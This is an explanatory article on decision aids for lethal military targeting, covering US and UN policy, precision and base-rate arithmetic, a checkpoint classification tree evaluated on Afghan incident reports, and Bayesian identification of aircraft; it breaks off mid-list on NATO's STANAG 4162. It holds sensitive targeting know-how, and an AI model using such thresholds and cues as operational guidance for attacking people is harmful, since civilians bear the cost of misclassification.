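# Decision trees, Bayesian networks and machine learning in lethal targeting: how they work, how they err and how people use them

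## What does a targeting decision aid do, and where does the human decide?

A targeting decision aid is software or a written procedure that gives a military user a classification, score, estimate or recommendation about whom or what to attack. A person reads the output and decides what to do with it; the aid does not order the attack. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used one such aid, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026.

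Decision aids can use quite different methods. A decision tree is a sequence of questions whose answers lead to a classification or a choice. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with probabilities that the user updates as evidence arrives. A classifier assigns cases to categories, usually by scoring each case and comparing the score with a threshold. In machine learning, the classifier derives its scoring from past examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

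Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that commanders were using computerised advice before the present interest in AI. Earlier systems ran on hand-written logical rules. The reported use of newer, statistical systems in Gaza and Ukraine drew diplomats' attention. Armed forces want decision aids because sensors produce more material than analysts can read, and because they hope to make faster and more consistent decisions. An aid may describe (flag the relevant item in a pile of intelligence), predict (estimate where an enemy column is heading) or recommend (propose a target, or a weapon to use on it). A single aid may do only one of these or all three.

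### The targeting cycle

Armed forces treat selecting and attacking targets as a cycle, which each doctrine divides differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Their scheme has no separate phase for approval. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. It is easier to see where a computed output enters if the work is divided into five steps: finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing.

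Finding means searching imagery, intercepted calls and other surveillance for anything worth a closer look. An aid filters this material and flags items. The output may be as simple as a box around a vehicle in a photograph, but it affects where analysts spend their time. A person may never look at an item the aid doesn't flag.

At the identifying step, someone has to judge whether a person or object is a lawful military target. The standard, called positive identification, requires a set degree of certainty that it is. Aids supply a label or score at this step, and often a priority. Blanchard and Bruun describe aids that compare a person's "pattern of life" (habitual behaviour recorded by surveillance) with that of people already under suspicion, and nominate the person as a potential target if the two correlate. If the aid also ranks its nominations, the ranking influences which ones staff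 take up.

Before approving a strike, a commander needs a choice of weapon and a collateral damage estimate, which is a calculation of the expected civilian harm. Software can help with both. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, that helps choose the munition for a given target. Some commentators also expect decision aids to improve the damage estimate by mapping critical infrastructure near the target. The law of armed conflict governs the approval itself, including how the commander must weigh civilian harm.

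During the strike, an aid can track the target or raise an alert when the target reaches a certain place. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does this with mobile phone locations. In the assessing step that follows, software can help estimate what the attack destroyed, and staff may return to the first step based on the result. In practice, the steps overlap and staff move back and forth between them.

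*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, follows one imaginary strike through this process. Analysts ask an aid for targets in their area. The aid combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate. An analyst picks one target and asks for strike options, and the aid pairs aircraft with munitions. When news arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the expected civilian harm goes up, and the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that against the chance of losing the target.

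An analyst sets the task and selects the target, and a commander authorises the strike. But each of them chooses from options that software has produced, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the aid has structured the decision before any human takes part. That is a fair description, though human staffs have always filtered what commanders see as well. With a human staff, a commander can ask an analyst why a building is on the list and judge the reply, but may or may not be able to question a software score in the same way.

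### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition does not mention AI, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

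An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision aid makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person accepts its output and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ. For the weapon, they are limits on where, for how long and against what it may operate, plus some means of shutting it down. Blanchard and Bruun argue that for a decision aid, the question is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase of targeting, while decision aids can shape nearly everything before and after it.

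Real equipment does not always fit the distinction. The US Patriot air defence system can fall into either category, depending on its mode. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. The boundary can also blur when an operator approves every recommendation without examining it. The operator is formally making a decision, but the practical result is close to that of a weapon in auto-fire.

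### Why the American rules stop short of decision aids

Directive 3000.09 requires that the systems it covers be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The systems must go through realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and trained operators must be able to understand their interfaces. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

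The directive's list of exclusions includes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen does not fire anything, so on a plain reading it is excluded. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say without qualification that the directive does not extend to decision aids. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise selected ones, so the testing rules apply to those functions when they are part of a weapon system. They do not apply to a stand-alone aid that passes its list to a separate aircraft or gun crew. The same ranking software could therefore fall under the directive or outside it, depending on what it is attached to. Whether the directive applies also depends on the definition of "weapon system", which the Department of Defense leaves to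 a separate military dictionary.

The gap rests on an assumption that an aid preserves human judgement because it only advises. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject this assumption and want the directive rewritten to cover aids. Among other things, they would require one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target, and operators to review every such target carefully. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), discusses moving the boundary itself by treating the "kill chain", the sequence that ends in a strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

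Some rules do cover stand-alone aids. The Pentagon has ethical principles for all its AI, and in 2021 it added a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, but it is doubtful how much these bind anyone. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The director of the review stressed that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage,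 and did not measure how often any system errs, but the answers suggest that these softer rules are a poor substitute for the directive.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum presents AI as a way to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and criticises earlier administrations for slowing its adoption. It does not name decision aids, but it separately orders a policy on AI in national security systems generally, which might cover them. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations, and what staff the department had assigned to limiting civilian harm from them. Just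 Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the new memorandum, described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline.

### Where states stood in 2026

States have debated autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but decision aids had no comparable forum. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways to proceed: bring aids into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or give them no special treatment. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, so the choice depends on political will.

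Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states at the 2026 conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, signed the closing recommendations. Under these, governments would do little more than assess risks more closely and document their decision process, so that somebody remains accountable.

The United Nations took up the subject through a resolution on military AI promoted by the Netherlands and South Korea. *UNGA 1C80*, a Dutch government statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, proposed three days of informal exchanges open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as states. The Assembly agreed in December 2025, and the meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. According to Klare, many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed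 judgement. The proposed measures ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information exchange. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants broadly agreed that talks should continue but reached no other consensus.

Campaigners wanted much more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June meeting, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It argued that armed forces are fielding decision aids faster than anyone can test them. The moratorium's scope would depend heavily on the meaning of "basis". It would clearly cover a system that nominates people for attack, but might not cover one that sorts photographs for an analyst who then checks each of them.

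The June exchanges were not binding. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, had to write a factual summary for the disarmament committee's next session, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the months in between to consider what the Assembly might do in the autumn. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the talks might grow into a single permanent forum, but expected the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

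### How often is a flag right?

Human approval protects civilians only to the extent that the human can catch the aid's mistakes, so it matters how many mistakes there are. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 vehicles on a road, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile vehicles and 5% of the others. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
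|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the aid examines, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the aid flags, here 9 in 10; the remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, and 5% of 990 is about 50 vehicles. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets. It follows from the other three:

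precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With these figures, the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%, so roughly six in seven flagged vehicles are harmless. An officer who hears that the aid "catches 90%" and concludes that a flagged vehicle is 90% likely to be hostile has overestimated the probability nearly sixfold.

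The problem comes from the base rate. On a road where 100 of the 1,000 vehicles are hostile, the same aid produces 90 true flags and 45 false ones, a precision of two thirds. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The aid classifies about 95% of vehicles correctly on the first road, but an aid that never flagged anything would score 99% there.

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the aid flags a case. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 1% but also lowers the detection rate to 70%. On the first road, the aid then correctly flags 7 hostile vehicles and wrongly flags about 10 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 41%, but three hostile vehicles get through instead of one. No formula can determine which setting is better, because that depends on how one weighs attacking a harmless vehicle against missing a hostile one.

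An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% prove true. If the aid in the table attached "90% confidence" to every flag, it would be badly calibrated, since only about 15% of its flags are right. Good calibration is not enough to make an aid useful. An aid that gave every vehicle on the road a 1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish hostile vehicles from the others.

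### How the person can err

The people who read the flags also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, more than its accuracy warrants. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong flag and attacks one of the 50 harmless vehicles, and errors of omission, in which a person misses the tenth hostile vehicle because the machine did not flag it.

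Algorithm aversion runs the other way: it is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. An officer who expects an ambush on that road will accept a flag more readily than one who expects a convoy of farmers, although the precision is 15% for both.

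## How does a decision tree separate an attacker from a civilian?

The term "decision tree" refers to two different tools. A decision-analysis tree lays out a person's choices, the chance events that may follow and the loss from each outcome. It needs a starting probability, and the user takes the choice with the lowest expected loss. A classification tree uses a series of questions to sort a case into a category, such as hostile or not hostile, and may not involve probabilities. A soldier watching a car approach a checkpoint could in principle use either tool.

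### From a probability to a decision

In the simplest decision-analysis tree, the soldier either attacks or holds fire. The car is a real threat with probability p, and harmless with probability 1 − p. Suppose that the two correct outcomes (attacking an attacker, sparing a civilian) cost nothing. The expected cost of attacking is then (1 − p) × C(wrong attack), and the expected cost of holding fire is p × C(missed threat). Attacking is the cheaper choice when

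(1 − p) × C(wrong attack) < p × C(missed threat)

which rearranges to

p > C(wrong attack) ÷ [C(wrong attack) + C(missed threat)]

The same formula sets the threshold of a classifier, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) explains, crediting the reasoning to Elkan.

If a wrong attack is assigned a loss of 9 and a missed threat a loss of 1, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. A soldier facing a car that is 80% likely to be hostile should then hold fire, because attacking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Swapping the two losses lowers the threshold to 0.1. Only their ratio matters, so losses of 90 and 10 also give 0.9.

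Soldiers at a checkpoint mostly signal, wait and look again, and this tree leaves those actions out. A medical paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), handles the equivalent problem by adding a test to the doctor's options. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats at once if it is above an upper one, and tests first if it is in between. A signal to stop is also a test, but the car keeps getting closer while the soldier waits to see whether it stops.

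### Who sets the costs?

Someone has to choose the penalty of 9 for a wrong attack, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. That means deciding how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare a civilian, and whether to count wider effects such as the anger of the dead person's relatives. The number of people in the car also matters. If the penalty for killing one civilian is 9, the penalty for killing a family of five might be 45, which would raise the threshold for firing on the family's car to about 0.98.

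Armies change these weights. In 2009, NATO commanders in Afghanistan called for "courageous restraint" because they thought civilian deaths were losing them the population's support (Felter and Shapiro, 2017, *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*). This raised C(wrong attack), so a soldier would have needed more certainty before firing at a car, even though the evidence about it was the same.

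Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone should set the threshold this way, so a planner who enters 9 and 1 is taking a position in a dispute, perhaps without realising it. Haque's *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) opposes the common "balancing approach", which varies the required certainty with military and humanitarian considerations. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to his later work, sets the bar at a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), which is the threshold the formula gives when both errors have equal weight. *In Dubious Battle* defends a broader decision-theoretic account of killing under uncertainty and rejects thresholds as the starting point.

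### The checkpoint tree

The formula also needs a value for p, which soldiers at a checkpoint cannot reliably estimate. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, faced this problem when designing a decision aid for NATO soldiers in Afghanistan. Suicide attacks by car were too rare to give a dependable frequency, and the researchers found no usable estimate in the literature or from experts, so they built a classification tree instead.

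The soldiers already had NATO's "escalation of force" guidelines, which listed five steps for an approaching vehicle: shout a warning, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, shoot at the grille or tyres, and finally destroy the vehicle. The guidelines did not specify when to move from one step to the next. New directives had reduced civilian deaths from close air support, where senior officers had to approve the use of force, from 359 in 2009 to 187 in 2011. But civilian deaths did not fall where individual soldiers had to judge threats themselves, with 36 in 2009, 45 in 2010 and 38 in 2011.

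Keller and Katsikopoulos's tree has three questions, in this order:

1. Does the vehicle have more than one occupant? If so, it is not hostile.
2. If the driver is alone, does he comply with signals by slowing down, stopping or moving out of the way? If not, the vehicle is hostile.
3. If a lone driver complies, is there any further sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report about a suspected car bomb? If so, the vehicle is hostile, and otherwise it is not.

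This is a fast-and-frugal tree, which means that at least one answer to each question ends the process. The user often needs only one piece of information.

Keller and Katsikopoulos took the questions from military literature, observation of training, and interviews with German armed forces instructors and personnel with combat experience. All the interviewees considered the number of occupants by far the strongest cue. Insurgents value people who are willing to blow themselves up, so putting two in one car would be a waste. But plenty of civilians drive alone, and treating every lone driver as hostile would produce a great many false alarms. The tree therefore uses the first question only to clear cars with more than one occupant. Compliance comes second because soldiers already relied on it and getting the car to stop is part of their job.

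The position of the exits affects how readily a tree classifies someone as hostile, just as a threshold would. In the companion paper *Tying up loose ends*, Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014) point out that three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order allow four different trees. One of them would clear any lone driver who complied, and would classify a lone driver who didn't comply as hostile only if there were another sign of a threat. It would flag fewer civilians but miss more attackers. Choosing among the four trees requires the same value judgement as choosing between costs of 9 and 1, but the judgement is harder to spot because it isn't expressed as a number.

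### Would it have saved lives?

Keller and Katsikopoulos tested the tree on military incident reports from Afghanistan, published by WikiLeaks and dated January 2004 to December 2009. They discarded 27 reports on which their two coders could not agree, leaving 1,060 reports of vehicles approaching NATO forces. In 1,053 of these incidents the occupants were not hostile, and soldiers killed or injured 204 of these occupants. The other seven incidents were successful suicide attacks. They had designed the tree before they obtained the reports, so they could not have tailored it to fit them.

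The soldiers had in effect used a tree with one question, which was whether the vehicle complied. They almost always escalated if it did not, and always stopped escalating if it did. The table compares the casualties they caused with the people the three-question tree would have labelled hostile.

| Non-hostile vehicles | Number | Civilians hurt by soldiers | Civilians the tree would label hostile |
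|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| Lone driver, did not comply | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| Lone driver, complied, no further sign | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Lone driver, complied, further sign | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

From these totals, Keller and Katsikopoulos calculate that the tree would have cut civilian casualties by more than 60%, from 204 to 78. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the first question, which clears the 890 vehicles with passengers. Among lone drivers who did not comply, the tree would have raised casualties from 10 to an estimated 74.

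The two totals are not directly comparable, however, because the 204 are people soldiers actually hurt, while the 78 are people the tree would have mislabelled. Comparing them assumes that soldiers would have hurt everyone labelled hostile and nobody else. Assuming they would have hurt everyone labelled hostile is too pessimistic, since they in fact hurt only 13 of those 78 people. Assuming they would have hurt nobody else is too optimistic, since Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that soldiers could still go as far as a warning shot against a vehicle the tree has cleared, and 33 of the 204 casualties occurred at the warning-shot stage. With the tree, the number of people hurt might have been above or below 78, depending on how soldiers acted on its labels.

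The number of civilians labelled hostile would also depend on how many warnings a soldier gives before answering the tree's second question, whether the driver complied. The paper's counts imply that all 1,053 vehicles ignored a signal at some stage, but the table treats 89 of the lone drivers as compliant, presumably because they stopped after a later warning.

The leaked reports omit cars that stopped at once or that nobody worried about, because soldiers wrote reports only after going beyond the first warning. A soldier writing afterwards may also know how many people were in the car from having walked up to it, whereas it can be hard to count them through a windscreen at night. Keller and Katsikopoulos acknowledge that soldiers might need telescopic sights or infrared equipment to do so.

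By a rough calculation, miscounting the people in vehicles could cancel more than half of the estimated reduction in casualties from 204 to 78. Suppose soldiers had mistaken one in ten of the 890 vehicles with passengers for a vehicle with a lone driver, and the tree had then labelled those 89 hostile at the same rate as the real lone drivers (78 in 163). That would add about 43 hostile labels, for vehicles carrying at least 85 people. The comparison of 204 with 78 assumes that soldiers hurt everyone labelled hostile, so all of these people would count as casualties.

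### Seven attacks

The data contain very little about attackers. Soldiers' reports on the seven suicide attacks describe the damage and each mention a single dead attacker, but they do not record whether the driver had complied or looked suspicious. Nobody can therefore calculate the tree's detection rate. Keller and Katsikopoulos can only argue that the tree would have identified any lone attacker who ignored signals or showed some other suspicious sign.

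Seven cases are also weak evidence that attackers drive alone. Even if one in four car bombs carried a passenger, there would be a 13% chance that none of the seven did.

If the tree had flagged all seven attackers, which is a generous assumption, it would have flagged 85 drivers in total, a precision of about 8%. By the cost formula, attacking all 85 would be worthwhile only if missing an attacker were more than about 11 times as bad as wrongly attacking a civilian. That ratio could be defensible, since a car bomb can kill many people, but somebody would have to justify it. Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that soldiers might begin with a warning shot or a disabling shot at a vehicle labelled hostile, rather than going straight to lethal fire.

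General Stanley McChrystal, who then commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, also suggested that real attackers were rare. He said that in more than nine months he knew of no case in which soldiers had hurt someone during an escalation of force and the vehicle had turned out to hold a bomb or weapons, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *We’ve Shot ‘An Amazing Number Of People’ Who Were Not Threats*.

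Because attacks were scarce, Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel simulated a variant of the tree that used speed instead of compliance. They asked five German instructors how often each kind of vehicle would appear and how often it would be a suicide attacker. All five had served in Kosovo and none in Afghanistan, and the paper concedes that their estimates are unlikely to be accurate. Together, their answers imply that about 21 of every 1,000 approaching vehicles would be suicide attackers, which seems very high.

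In the simulation, the best combinations of questions and escalation steps killed or injured about 80% of the attackers and 2% of the civilians. At the instructors' base rate, about 17 attackers and 20 civilians would be killed or injured for every 1,000 vehicles. If only one vehicle in 1,000 were an attacker, the same rates would mean about 25 civilians killed or injured for each attacker. The simulation could not test the first question, because the instructors had put the chance that an attacker would have passengers at zero.

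The tree does not seem to have been tested in a field trial. Officers gave Keller and Katsikopoulos favourable feedback and invited them to write a best-practice report for the German armed forces, but expert approval is weak evidence that a rule identifies attackers. *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) describes a three-cue rule, developed with British Army experts, that predicted about 80% of the experts' infantry decisions. Such a rule can match expert judgement closely and still repeat the experts' mistakes.

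### Once attackers know the questions

Insurgents can learn the checkpoint tree's three questions in a minute, just as soldiers can. An insurgent's obvious response is to put a second person in the car. Keller and Katsikopoulos raise this possibility and reply that designers could adapt the tree to the new data, but that data would come from a successful bombing.

Something similar had already happened in Iraq. In March 2007, according to the US military account in the Los Angeles Times' *Bombers are said to use young decoys*, soldiers in Baghdad stopped a car but let it through because there were children in the back seat. The adults parked near a market, ran, and detonated the car with the children inside, killing them and three bystanders. CBS News' *Iraqi Police* reported an account from Iraqi police that appeared to confirm this, though they said the driver pointed out the children to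 get permission to park. A US general called it the first reported use of children in such an attack.

The case undermines the reasoning behind the first question. Sending two willing bombers in one car may well be wasteful, but a passenger doesn't have to be a willing bomber, and the attackers in Baghdad didn't lose even the driver. One case cannot show how often insurgents would do this, and many would presumably refuse, but a published rule that clears every car with a passenger gives them a reason to try. Compliance is even easier to fake, because the driver only has to slow down. The third question is meant to catch this, but it works only if the soldier has intelligence about the car or notices something wrong.

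### What soldiers reacted to without an aid

Without a simple tree, soldiers did not judge each case carefully. *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) reviews 154 declassified reports of incidents at US-led coalition checkpoints in Iraq, where soldiers were at one point killing or wounding an average of one civilian a day. In one incident, soldiers shot a man who was wandering in the road with a raw potato that they took for a grenade. In others, they pursued and shot a man who had made a "suspicious U-turn", and killed a three-year-old boy in a taxi that was going unusually fast. A rubbish-truck driver died after falling asleep in his cab at the side of the road.

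Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, a summary of the study, lists other behaviour that preceded shootings: drifting into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact, walking erratically and becoming agitated. Simply being a "military-age male" made soldiers uneasy, especially where attacks had happened before. When investigators asked only for the facts, soldiers still talked about bad feelings and gut instinct.

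Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 of the 154 incidents and broken them in five. These findings should be treated with some caution because the investigators were the military's own officers. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's log of such files, *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, one officer cleared soldiers over an Iraqi man's death without taking a statement from any Iraqi witness. But if the findings are even roughly right, the rules allowed most of these shootings. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) attributes mistaken judgements of hostile intent in Iraq and Afghanistan to flaws in the rule combined with poor application in the field.

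Gregory partly agrees with that criticism. But he argues that soldiers were making "affective judgements", fast and partly unconscious reactions shaped by assumptions about race and gender, and that clearer rules would not remove these. If he is right, the checkpoint tree would help with part of the problem. A bad feeling is less likely to affect a count of occupants than a judgement about whether a driver looks nervous, and the tree would have cleared the taxi at the first question. It would not have applied to the man with the potato, because Keller and Katsikopoulos left out people on foot. A bad feeling can also still affect the answer to the third question. Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel admit that a catch-all cue such as "other threat information" makes the judgement more subjective.

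The Iraqi files cover incidents in which someone was hurt and omit all the fast or agitated drivers whom soldiers let pass, so they don't provide enough data to calculate a false alarm rate for the soldiers' cues. They do show that soldiers could take ordinary behaviour for an attack.

### How single trees go wrong

Trees also make mistakes that come from their structure, however carefully someone answers the questions.

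One source of error is the hard cut-off. The variant tree asks whether a vehicle's speed is "high", so someone has to decide what speed counts as high. Two cars travelling at almost the same speed can fall on different sides of that cut-off and get different labels, while a car just over it gets the same answer as one going twice as fast. A small error in judging speed can therefore change the label. Patriot's classification rules also depend on fixed criteria.

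A tree also cannot revise an early answer. Suppose that two men drive up in a car that matches an intelligence warning, with weapons visible, and ignore every signal. The checkpoint tree classifies the car as not hostile because it has two occupants, and checks no further cues. A scoring method that added up the cues would let the later evidence outweigh the first. No soldier would obey the tree here, and probably no officer would want him to. But if soldiers may overrule the first answer when they feel strongly enough, the estimate of 78 casualties no longer applies.

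The third problem, overfitting, arises when a computer learns the tree from data. The program tries possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the past cases, and repeats this within each branch. With few cases, it will find questions that separate them by chance. Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel cite a comparison on 11 medical problems in which the accuracy of learned trees fell by 17% when they classified new cases instead of the ones they had learned from, even though those made up 90% of the data.

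Simple hand-built rules have fewer parts to get wrong, but they do not always perform better. In a comparison across 30 datasets that Keller and Katsikopoulos review, the best standard statistical model beat the best fast-and-frugal tree by 82% to 78% with plenty of data and 76% to 75% with little.

The Afghan reports show how scarce the data can be. The number of occupants is the only cue recorded for the seven attackers, so a program could learn nothing else about them. Keller and Katsikopoulos expect that it would call every lone driver hostile. By the formula, it would do so only if it treated a missed attacker as more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, because the reports contain 163 harmless lone drivers and 7 attackers. If it treated both errors as equally bad, it would call nobody hostile and miss all seven attackers. Random forests, which combine many trees grown on different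 samples of the data, are less erratic than single trees, but they would have had the same seven attacks to learn from.

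## How does a Bayesian network combine evidence about a target?

In a Bayesian network, each piece of evidence can raise or lower the probability of every hypothesis, whereas the checkpoint tree can reach a decision before using all the evidence. But somebody has to state in numbers how often each piece of evidence would appear if the target were hostile, and how often if it were not.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

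*A Tutorial on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Krieg, 2001), written for Australia's defence research organisation, explains the method with a small network for identifying aircraft. Each node is a variable with a fixed list of possible states. Speed can be slow, moderate or fast, and the answer to an electronic "friend or foe" query can be friend, neutral or no response. Other nodes stand for what the operator wants to know but cannot observe, such as the aircraft's type and whether it is hostile. Arrows usually run from cause to effect. An aircraft's type influences how fast it flies, so an arrow points from type to speed.

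Every node with an incoming arrow has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The table for speed would give the probabilities of slow, moderate and fast flight for a fighter, for an airliner, and so on. A node with no incoming arrow has only a prior, the probability of each state before any evidence arrives.

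When a radar measures the aircraft's speed, the software fixes the state of the speed node and recalculates the probabilities of the other nodes. The calculation can run against the direction of the arrows. For example, a high speed makes "fighter" more likely and "balloon" less likely, which changes the probability that the aircraft is hostile. This updated probability, called the posterior, is the starting point for the next report.

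A missing arrow between two variables also represents an assumption that neither directly influences the other. Krieg found it unclear whether an aircraft's identity determines its type or the reverse, so he added a node for nationality with arrows to both.

A node's table doubles in length with each yes-or-no cause, so a yes-or-no node with ten such causes needs 1,024 rows. Designers can reduce this to about ten numbers by assuming that each cause works separately, a shortcut known as a noisy-OR gate. But the basic version also assumes that the event cannot happen when all the listed causes are absent, so it leaves out any cause the designers did not think of.

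### A silent aircraft outside its corridor

For two hypotheses, the updating rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if hostile) ÷ P(evidence if civilian)

Suppose an air-defence officer is watching an unidentified aircraft. (The figures are invented.) In this sector, 5% of aircraft are hostile and the rest are civilian. The aircraft does not answer an identification query, which is true of 95% of hostile aircraft and 10% of civilian ones. It is also outside its air corridor, as are 60% of hostile aircraft and 10% of civilian ones.

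The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, and being off course has one of 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6. If the two facts are independent within each group of aircraft, the officer can multiply them:

(1 ÷ 19) × 9.5 × 6 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%. Silence alone would have raised the probability from 5% to 33%. The order of the two reports does not affect the result.

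This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An electrical failure could silence a civilian aircraft's transponder (the device that answers the query) and also disable its navigation equipment. Suppose such failures are common enough that a silent civilian aircraft is off course half the time, while the figures for hostile aircraft stay the same. Once the officer knows the aircraft is silent, being off course has a likelihood ratio of only 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2. The posterior odds are then (1 ÷ 19) × 9.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, or a probability of 37.5%.

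Of 1,000 aircraft, 50 are hostile, and about 28 or 29 of those are both silent and off course. Among the 950 civilian aircraft, 9 or 10 would be both if the two facts were independent, but 47 or 48 would be if one fault often caused both. In either case, 10% of civilian aircraft are silent and 10% are off course, so an officer who had looked up only those two percentages could not tell which case applied.

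The prior matters just as much:

| Share of aircraft that are hostile | Posterior if the facts are independent | Posterior with the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 37% | about 10% |
| 5% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 20% | about 93% | about 74% |

The aircraft behaves the same way in all six cases, but only one of these results is above the 0.9 threshold we found for the soldier at the checkpoint, where one error was treated as nine times as bad as the other.

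### Adding the fault to the network

A network can represent the fault as a node of its own, with arrows to both silence and course. These tables come close to reproducing the figures above, if 4.7% of aircraft of either kind have the fault:

| Aircraft | Fault | Chance of silence | Chance of being off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Civilian | No | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Hostile | Yes | 100% | 100% |
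| Hostile | No | 94.8% | 58% |

With these numbers the network again gives a 37.5% probability that a silent, off-course aircraft is hostile. It can also use information that the simple multiplication could not. If the pilot reports an electrical failure by hand-held radio and the officer believes him, the fault explains both the silence and the course, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile drops back to the prior of 5%. Krieg calls this "explaining away". A hostile pilot could tell the same story, so a careful designer would add a node for the radio message and a table of how often each kind of pilot would send it.

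### NATO's process for combining identification reports

NATO has standardised a calculation of this kind as STANAG 4162, the Identification Data Combining Process. (A STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement.) Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, describes how it works and how his employer, Airbus, extended it to new sensors. According to him, airborne reconnaissance systems and several naval and ground-based air-defence systems already use the process. It has six main steps:

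1. The system attaches each sensor report to a track, the record of one moving object.
2. It looks up how likely the sensor is to make that report for each property the object might have, such as a working transponder or none.
3. It uses a second table, of how common each property is among friendly, enemy and non-aligned objects, civilian and military, to convert the result into likelihoods for those six classes.
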